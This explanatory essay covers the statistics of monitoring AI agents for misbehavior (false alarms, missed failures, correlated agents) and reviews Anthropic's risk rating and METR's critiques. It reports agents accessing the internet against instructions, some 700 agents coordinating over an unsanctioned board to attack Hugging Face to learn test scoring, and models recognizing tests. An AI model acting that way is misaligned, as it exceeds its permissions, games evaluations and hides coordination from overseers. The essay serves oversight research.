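Dividing by every transcript searched also makes the incidents look rarer than they were. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. Among the 141,000 transcripts where internet access seemed possible, there were three incidents, or 1 in 47,000, which is about 2,600 times as high. The same caution applies to OpenAI's limit. If only one coding task in 1,000 offered an opportunity for serious harm, 30 million records would contain 30,000 opportunities. Even with a perfect monitor, zero alerts would then be consistent with misbehavior in as many as 1 of every 10,000 opportunities.

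### How false alarms hide a doubling

A monitor's specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Suppose a monitor in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| Per 100,000 turns | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 20 |
| Real failures flagged | 9 | 18 |
| Harmless turns flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total alerts | 109 | 118 |

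Misbehavior has doubled, but alerts have risen by only 8%. An auditor who counted alerts without reading them would need about 860,000 turns to detect the increase with 80% power, even if they knew the old model's alert rate exactly.

If the auditor knows the sensitivity s and the specificity c, the true rate can be recovered from the share of turns that trigger an alert, a. Alerts come from real failures and from harmless turns, so

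a = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates measured with imperfect tests. With 118 alerts per 100,000 turns, it gives a corrected rate of 0.00018/0.899, or about 20 per 100,000 turns. Rates measured by the graders in OpenAI's deployment simulations need the same correction.

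For rare events, the result depends heavily on specificity. In the next table, the true rate is always 10 per 100,000 and the auditor assumes a specificity of 99.9%.

| Actual specificity | Alerts per 100,000 turns | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.91% | 99 | −1 |
| 99.90% | 109 | 10 |
| 99.89% | 119 | 21 |
| 99.88% | 129 | 32 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the specificity is enough to double the estimated rate or make it negative, which is impossible. A small change in what users ask could easily shift it that much. Measuring the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 1 per 100,000 would take about 10 million turns that the auditor knew to be harmless.

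OpenAI's monitor seems to have far fewer false alarms. Even if all 1,000 moderate alerts in 30 million records were false, the false alarm rate would be only about 3 per 100,000. At that rate, the doubling in the running example would raise alerts from about 12 to 21 per 100,000, which is much easier to notice. The main uncertainty about OpenAI's figures is therefore what the monitor missed.

### Reading alerts and non-alerts

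Human reviewers can remove most of the false-alarm problem by reading the alerts. In the running example, they would confirm 9 real failures per 100,000 turns with the old model and 18 with the new one, whatever the monitor's specificity. Detecting the doubling would then take about 89,000 turns, but the reviewers would read only the 100 or so that triggered alerts, instead of 80,000.

When there are too many alerts to read, reviewers can read a random sample. If 15% of the sampled alerts are real failures and the monitor raises 118 alerts per 100,000 turns, it is catching about 18 real failures per 100,000 turns.

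A company that reviews only alerts can still miss a doubling of the failure rate if its monitor is worse at detecting the new model's failures. If the rate rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000 turns but the monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, it will flag 9 failures per 100,000 turns with both models. Reviewers therefore also need to read some turns that triggered no alert. A simple random sample of these turns isn't very informative. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no failures, the rate of missed failures is probably below 100 per 100,000, but that limit is ten times the old model's total failure rate.

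A better method is to read more of the turns that score just below the monitor's alert threshold. Suppose that 10,000 of a million turns fall in this group, and reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and find four failures. Each turn they read represents five, so the estimate is 20 missed failures in this group, or 2 per 100,000 of all turns. Turns with lower scores still need their own sample. Failures are hardest to count there, so staged cases are a useful second check.

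### How many events are 700 agents?

All of these calculations assume that one record's outcome doesn't affect another's. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym, intending each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the tests were scored.

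Those 700 agents shared ideas and divided up the work, so they did not make 700 independent decisions to start an attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received assignments traceable to a single organizing agent.

Statisticians account for this kind of dependence with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. For a group of m observations it is

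m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two members of the group. It is 0 if their outcomes are independent and 1 if they always act alike. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. The table shows how precise that figure would be as an estimate of how often agents join in such situations.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Standard error of the 58% |
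|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 92 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 35 |
| 1 | 1 | 49 |

If the correlation between agents is even 0.1, 1,200 agents provide only as much evidence as 10 independent ones. Nobody can calculate the real correlation from this incident, because that would require comparing several separate groups of agents.

The 700 agents are much closer to one event than to 700 when estimating how often such attacks begin. If one attack occurs in one large run, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of attacks per run goes from about one in 40 runs to more than five in every run. The 700 agents do help in estimating how much damage an attack can cause. They are also evidence that agents were commonly willing to join once the attack was under way, since agents joined despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks.

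Anthropic's four incidents also had a common cause. They all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published before the fourth incident was disclosed, blames failures of operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing the configuration would probably prevent a repeat of these incidents, but the models could show the same tendencies elsewhere.

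Zero alerts also prove less when the records are not independent. If OpenAI's 30 million coding records came in batches of 1,000 similar tasks, and the agents in each batch either all misbehaved or all behaved well, there would be only 30,000 independent observations. With a perfect monitor, zero alerts would then put the upper limit on the misbehavior rate at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million.

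### When a new model arrives

An upper limit on the rate of misbehavior applies only to the models and conditions that produced the data. OpenAI published its monitoring results in March 2026. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The agents in July's attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent.

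These cases don't prove the March results wrong. Most happened later, and the July attack took place during a test, not in the staff's ordinary coding work. The 19 cases also can't show that misbehavior became more common, because there is no count of the tasks they came from and OpenAI may have been looking harder. But the March results gave no statistical basis for predicting how later models would behave.

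A new model starts with no records of its own. If a company has 30 million clean records from the old model and 300,000 from the new one, a perfect monitor gives limits of 1 in 10 million for the old model and 1 in 100,000 for the new one. If the models are similar, the company could count each old record as a fraction of a new one instead of ignoring the old records completely. At 1%, the old records would add the equivalent of 300,000 new ones and lower the new model's limit to 1 in 200,000. But the 1% is a judgment about how similar the models are, and the company can't justify it using the clean records.

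Thirty million records in five months is about 200,000 a day. At that pace, a new model would need 15 days without an alert to reach a limit of 1 in a million, and five months to reach 1 in 10 million. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 after about three months, so a company may replace a model before it has enough records to reach 1 in 10 million. OpenAI's five months of results probably also combined several models, in which case the newest might account for only a small share of the records.

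Outside assessments usually specify a date or period for the same reason. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

### Anthropic's low rating and METR's review

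In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the rating had been "very low" in February and that the company attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic therefore raised its estimate after only a few incidents and did not require a statistically significant increase.

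Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. The company considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It thinks it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

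Four arguments support the claim that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". They concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Individually, the arguments support only conclusions such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", but together they are supposed to justify the stronger claim.

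Combining several arguments adds less support for a conclusion if the arguments could fail together. Suppose four arguments each have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails only if all four are wrong. That happens 1 time in 256 if the errors are independent, but 1 time in 4 if a single mistake would undermine all four.

Anthropic lists several ways the assessment could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as the models get larger.

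In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

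Their doubts are partly about sensitivity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the tests and monitors never raise a false alarm. If they have a 90% chance of detecting the problem, a clean result lowers the probability of dangerous misalignment to 1.1%. With a 50% chance of detection, it falls to 5.3%, and with a 10% chance, only to 9.1%. METR (2026) had made a similar objection in March to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, because a model may notice that it is being tested.

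Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. More generally, Cotra writes that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. For example, neither Anthropic nor its reviewers could test a claim that risk is "low" the way they could test a rate of 10 per 100,000.

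If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, that reassurance will weaken as they improve, even if the monitors still raise no alerts. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had much more access to non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not.
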